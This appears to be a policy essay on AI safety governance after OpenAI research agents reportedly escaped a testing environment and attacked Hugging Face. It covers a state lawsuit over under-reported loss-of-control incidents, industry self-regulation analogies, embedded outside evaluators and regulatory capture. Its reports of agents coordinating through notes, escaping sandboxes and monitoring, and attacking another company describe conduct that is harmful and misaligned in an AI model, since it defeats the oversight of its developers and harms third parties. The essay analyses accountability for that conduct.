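California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, here meaning a danger to the public at large. It also claims that OpenAI broke a state law on unfair competition, which covers business conduct that is illegal, unfair or deceptive (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A state can make both claims without showing that a company broke its own safety framework.

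Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. They would be far larger if the court counted every Californian who had seen a misleading statement, but the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

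The most important allegation for the value of safety publications is that OpenAI left most incidents out of them. According to California, the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the state filed its case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* adds that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

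The gap does not prove deception. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean agents carried out 80 successful attacks, and many of the incidents may have been minor. OpenAI may have disclosed the worst 27, and OpenAI itself gave investigators the larger number. But without at least a one-line description of each incident, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made a sensible selection or one that flattered it. Minor failures often precede serious ones, which is why airlines and air traffic controllers report near misses. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other notes for two months before they attacked anyone.

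According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. The strength of this charge will depend largely on the exact wording of those assurances and when OpenAI gave them. OpenAI concedes in its own report that monitoring had concentrated on other work, which makes the charge harder to dismiss. In a heading in the same report, OpenAI claims that tests like ExploitGym took place "in a secure environment", but a few pages later it describes how the agents got out.

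OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said that OpenAI took misalignment seriously, had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it since the breach, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other developers do have the problem. California has not yet proved its charges that OpenAI was unusually reckless and that it misled the public, but Pusateri's reply answers the first better than the second, since a company can share a common problem and still describe it inaccurately.

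### The man who oversaw the safety reports

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This work put him in a good position to judge how OpenAI's safety documents related to its decisions.

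Robinson wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted safeguards more like those used in aviation and nuclear power. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from their failures.

The Hugging Face attack was small enough to survive, and OpenAI learned from it. But under iterative deployment, the lessons were supposed to come from customers' use of released models, and OpenAI learned of its role in this attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. Supporters of iterative deployment could fairly call the July attack a success for trial and error, since one damaging accident led to better sandboxes and monitoring, but Robinson objects that the next accident may be too large to learn from.

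An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company made sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. The second claim is true, as the pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show, but the pauses came after July, when OpenAI was running a model it had plainly failed to manage or secure. That failure is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

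The Indian Express quotes Robinson criticising the company's pace and lack of care, but not saying that the reports he oversaw were false. A company can test a model carefully and describe the results accurately while running something more dangerous elsewhere in the company.

### Published reports as evidence and as prevention

Almost everything the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from documents that OpenAI published or allowed METR to publish. The two reports total well over 100 pages, and OpenAI included facts that make it look bad, such as the decision to let the June test continue. That much disclosure is good evidence that OpenAI wanted other developers to learn from the attack and was not interested only in its image, although Hugging Face had already revealed the break-in and silence would have been risky.

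This kind of frankness carries legal risk. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own research and disclosures against it. If the lawsuit succeeds, other companies' lawyers may conclude that their companies should write less down. A court could avoid that result by penalising OpenAI for what it hid or misdescribed, not for what it admitted, but executives will decide what to publish long before any judgment.

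The publications did far less to prevent the attack. The staff on call on 27 June and the managers who restarted the tests on 7 July could have stopped it, but they needed a rule for when to stop and the authority to enforce it, which neither a research paper nor a system card gave them. System cards were especially unlikely to help, because OpenAI writes them for models it is about to launch. It never planned to launch the research model that led the attack, so Robinson would have had no system card to oversee.

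## Whether outside checks turn promises into constraints

A rule for when to stop a test could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but somebody would have had to make OpenAI follow it. Managers are poorly placed to enforce a rule meant to restrain them. This suggests that voluntary promises lower risk when outsiders can check whether a company keeps them and can punish it when it doesn't, and that without those checks, competition slowly turns the promises into publicity.

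A company that cares only about money will pay for a safeguard if:

cost of the safeguard < chance of getting caught without it × penalty

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and the company has $40 billion in annual revenue. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, so avoiding the fine for a single violation would not justify the cost, even if the company were certain to get caught. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion in this case, so the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of a maximum fine is above about 4%.

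A company that cares about safety would adopt some safeguards even without the threat of penalties. Outside checks still help it, because it can take more precautions without falling behind if it knows that its rivals are doing the same.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and other hazards that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme did not require outside audits, and the association had no serious penalty for members that ignored the codes. AI safety frameworks also began largely without required outside audits or serious penalties.

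King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme became cleaner. They took the toxic emissions that about 3,600 chemical facilities reported under federal law from 1987 to 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse pollution records had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than to be held to its standards.

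Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a similar result in 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so a simple comparison can confuse the effect of membership with existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. After correcting for this statistically, the researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so this increase put members roughly three and a half years behind similar non-members.

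By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. This counts against a purely cynical view of the programme, since members achieved the reduction without compulsory audits.

One possible explanation is that accidents harm companies directly. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant, injures its workers and brings lawsuits and press coverage, while extra emissions harm the neighbours slowly and cost the owner little. Members may have followed the codes where failure would hurt them anyway. If AI developers behave similarly, they will be most careful about failures that customers notice and least careful about hazards inside the company that have not yet hurt anyone. Everyone would notice a catastrophe, but punishing the company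 afterwards would not prevent it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Chemical companies already had to obey laws on pollution and workplace safety, so a voluntary programme had less to achieve than AI frameworks do. But researchers could judge Responsible Care only because the government had made every plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. AI developers have no equivalent duty to publish how often their agents escape or their safeguards fail. Nearly all the leading developers also have frameworks now, so there is no good group of developers without one to compare them with.

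### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Nuclear power is the best example of an industry policing itself. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by the end of the year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches the operators work and rates the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with other utilities' plants.

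Bad INPO ratings cost nuclear operators money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers, and an operator can owe more than $150 million for each reactor it runs. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident could have ruined all the operators.

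INPO's president told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but now usually went a full year without an automatic shutdown. INPO can't take all the credit, because over the same period government regulation became stricter and operators gained experience, and plants also earn more money when their reactors run without interruption.

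Peer pressure also failed at least once. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The owner's top executives left only after the shutdown had cut off the company's income from the plant and INPO had then taken its complaints to the board.

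The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its plant reports confidential, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read them. An outside check therefore doesn't have to be public to work, as long as somebody with power over the company sees the results.

To some extent, an accident at one AI developer affects the others. After the July attack, six companies signed a White House accord on safety, although OpenAI's agents had caused the damage at Hugging Face. But AI developers compete directly, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and could share operating secrets without losing customers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that developers worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

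Nuclear inspectors also know what a well-run reactor looks like, but nobody has yet operated a superhuman AI system safely. Insurance may not work either. Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. And no American regulator has the power over AI developers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactor operators.

### The laws behind the frameworks

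Governments have nevertheless begun to give the companies' promises some legal force. The start dates for the American states come from the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

| Measure | When it applies | What companies must do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents | State agencies |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | A state office |
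| Illinois's law | Audits from 2028 | Have an annual independent audit of compliance | Outside auditors |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test the riskiest models, secure them and report serious incidents | The European Commission |
| White House accord | Since September 2026 | Work with outside auditors or evaluators, voluntarily | Whoever the company admits |

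California's law has become a model for other states. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that the state relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Officials may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

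How much California can verify depends on decisions it has yet to make well. According to Ziosi, these include which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials sort incident reports. The state also needs enough information on serious incidents and more organisations that can evaluate models, and it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Gallagher is harsher, saying current law provides no mechanism for independent verification. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because California can question a company's claims but doesn't send inspectors or require regular audits. Illinois will require audits, but how useful they are depends on the document the auditor checks. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its thin Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

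A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a minimum standard, as the European Union has partly done. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them in tests, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and impose fines. On paper, these powers are closer to the NRC's than those of any other measure in the table. The Commission has had them for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether companies fear them.

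By contrast, nobody can punish a company for ignoring the White House accord, a weakness it shares with early Responsible Care. But the accord may already have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its new programme of outside assessments supports its commitments under the accord.

### The assessors OpenAI admitted

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research and METR, which had both tested its models before, along with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

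| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
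| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more access than outsiders used to get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) reports that evaluators had between a few days and two weeks before launch for several earlier models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, and they published only a summary.

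Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce says it takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected the conclusions.

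OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. The report also cannot include results about internal-only models, which matters because one such model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Like the NRC, which sees INPO's reports in full, the committee has authority, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

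Apollo has similar rights and limits. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can remove evidence because it is confidential but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly as an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers who know that OpenAI withheld relevant evidence can trust a reassuring conclusion less.

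Several critics think the agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to talk to staff it hasn't already approved.

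Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. Three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers accused the company of retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

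Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening but points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even excellent assessments could therefore fail to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR considerably more freedom a month earlier. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

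UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that METR can publicly explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the decision. By contrast, evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Letting trusted outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions is a sensible way around this. Readers don't have to take Anthropic's word for a claim if METR has examined the records behind it.

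Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. A bank can't dismiss its inspectors, and their regulator can punish it. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which is a real penalty for a company that markets itself as careful, but it can't stop a release. Anthropic can also choose a different evaluator next year.

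### Who checks the evaluators

An outside check is worth little if the evaluator wants to please the company. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has independence rules that address whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the developer at that time. The rules do not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, according to Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

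METR assessed Anthropic before Anthropic's share sale, and one person who worked on the assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still correctly recorded that nobody was working for both organisations. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman could criticise this only because it did. A stricter rule would have kept that person off the evaluation.

Goodfire's position is awkward too. It is now assessing OpenAI, but Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in it in 2025. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

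Banning evaluators with any connection to a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who understand the models. Changing how evaluators are chosen and paid may be more practical, and good experimental evidence supports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements.

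Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The same changes would remove much of AI evaluators' incentive to make errors that favor the company. Evaluators would still make honest mistakes, because judging whether a model is deceptive is much harder than measuring smoke. OpenAI and Anthropic currently choose their own assessors and control whether the work continues, though OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

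### How company policies became law

Lawmakers in California and New York, and the drafters of the European code of practice, built on the companies' existing frameworks. Gallagher says they had to work with the industry's approach to get anything passed. Company publications probably helped produce these laws, as Karnofsky had hoped, partly because they made it difficult for companies to argue that publishing a framework was impossible.

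They also shaped the laws to suit the companies, which still decide what their frameworks contain. But the alternative may have been no law at all. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that required outside audits. OpenAI had opposed it. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, passed the following year after legislators removed an audit requirement. A critic therefore has to show that the companies' influence blocked a better law that could have passed.

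The policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of detailed requirements by arguing that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write them but doesn't want companies to do it either. She points to accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards for American public companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this alternative to company control comes partly from inside an AI company.

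### Amodei's call for a slower pace and Anthropic's bill

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators with good access could support a slowdown by checking whether rival companies were really slowing down. But AI companies and the Trump administration have also promoted independent evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it, so outside evaluation could also be used to argue against a pause.

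Anthropic has turned some of its policy proposals into a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft and the framework behind it. The rules would cover only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce.

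Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review every covered developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This would improve on SB 53 and the White House accord, because developers could not refuse a review and the evaluators would answer to a government body as well as to the company.

The power to stop a model is much weaker. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably and soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

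Courts protect companies from arbitrary officials, but the evidence for AI risk is often too uncertain to satisfy a judge. For months, Anthropic could not show convincingly whether its models posed a high biological risk. A government lawyer with the same evidence would probably lose, even if a cautious regulator would have ordered a delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before it closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

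The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies would follow one national rule instead of several slightly different ones, and that rule could cover states that have no AI law. But Illinois might lose its audits before they begin, and states could no longer try stricter rules in these areas. The draft is private and early, and Congress is considering competing proposals, so its final effect is unclear.

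### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal outcome, because companies care intensely about the rules for their own industry while most voters barely notice them.

Large companies can benefit from rules that cost them money if those rules burden smaller competitors more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $500 million spends 4%. Rules against open-weight models could be even more valuable to the leading developers, since these models are cheap competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind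 the leading American closed models.

Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, warns in the same article against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. An agreement to slow down would resemble a cartel in that competitors would jointly limit what they produce. Both critics still think the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

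The best reply is that a rule can be good even if it benefits the company asking for it. Airlines benefit when regulators ground a careless competitor, and so do passengers. Anthropic's size thresholds would also exempt small start-ups, which weakens the usual charge that companies want rules to keep out small competitors. Companies are not alone in asking for rules, since many academics with no shares in a frontier developer also fear a catastrophe.

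Companies can influence government through people as well as through rules. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to frontier developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Another, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under SB 53. Officials and evaluators who hope for a job at an AI company have a reason not to offend it, though these moves don't show that anyone's work was biased. A regulator would also struggle to understand the industry if it never hired people familiar with it.

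Examining each provision is more useful than guessing at the motives behind a whole bill. In Anthropic's draft, compulsory reviews and incident reports would burden Anthropic itself, while the override of state laws and the narrow power to halt a model would lighten its burden. Bargaining in Congress could separate these two sets of provisions. The charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker if Anthropic still supported the bill without the override, and much stronger if it gave up the compulsory reviews to keep the override.
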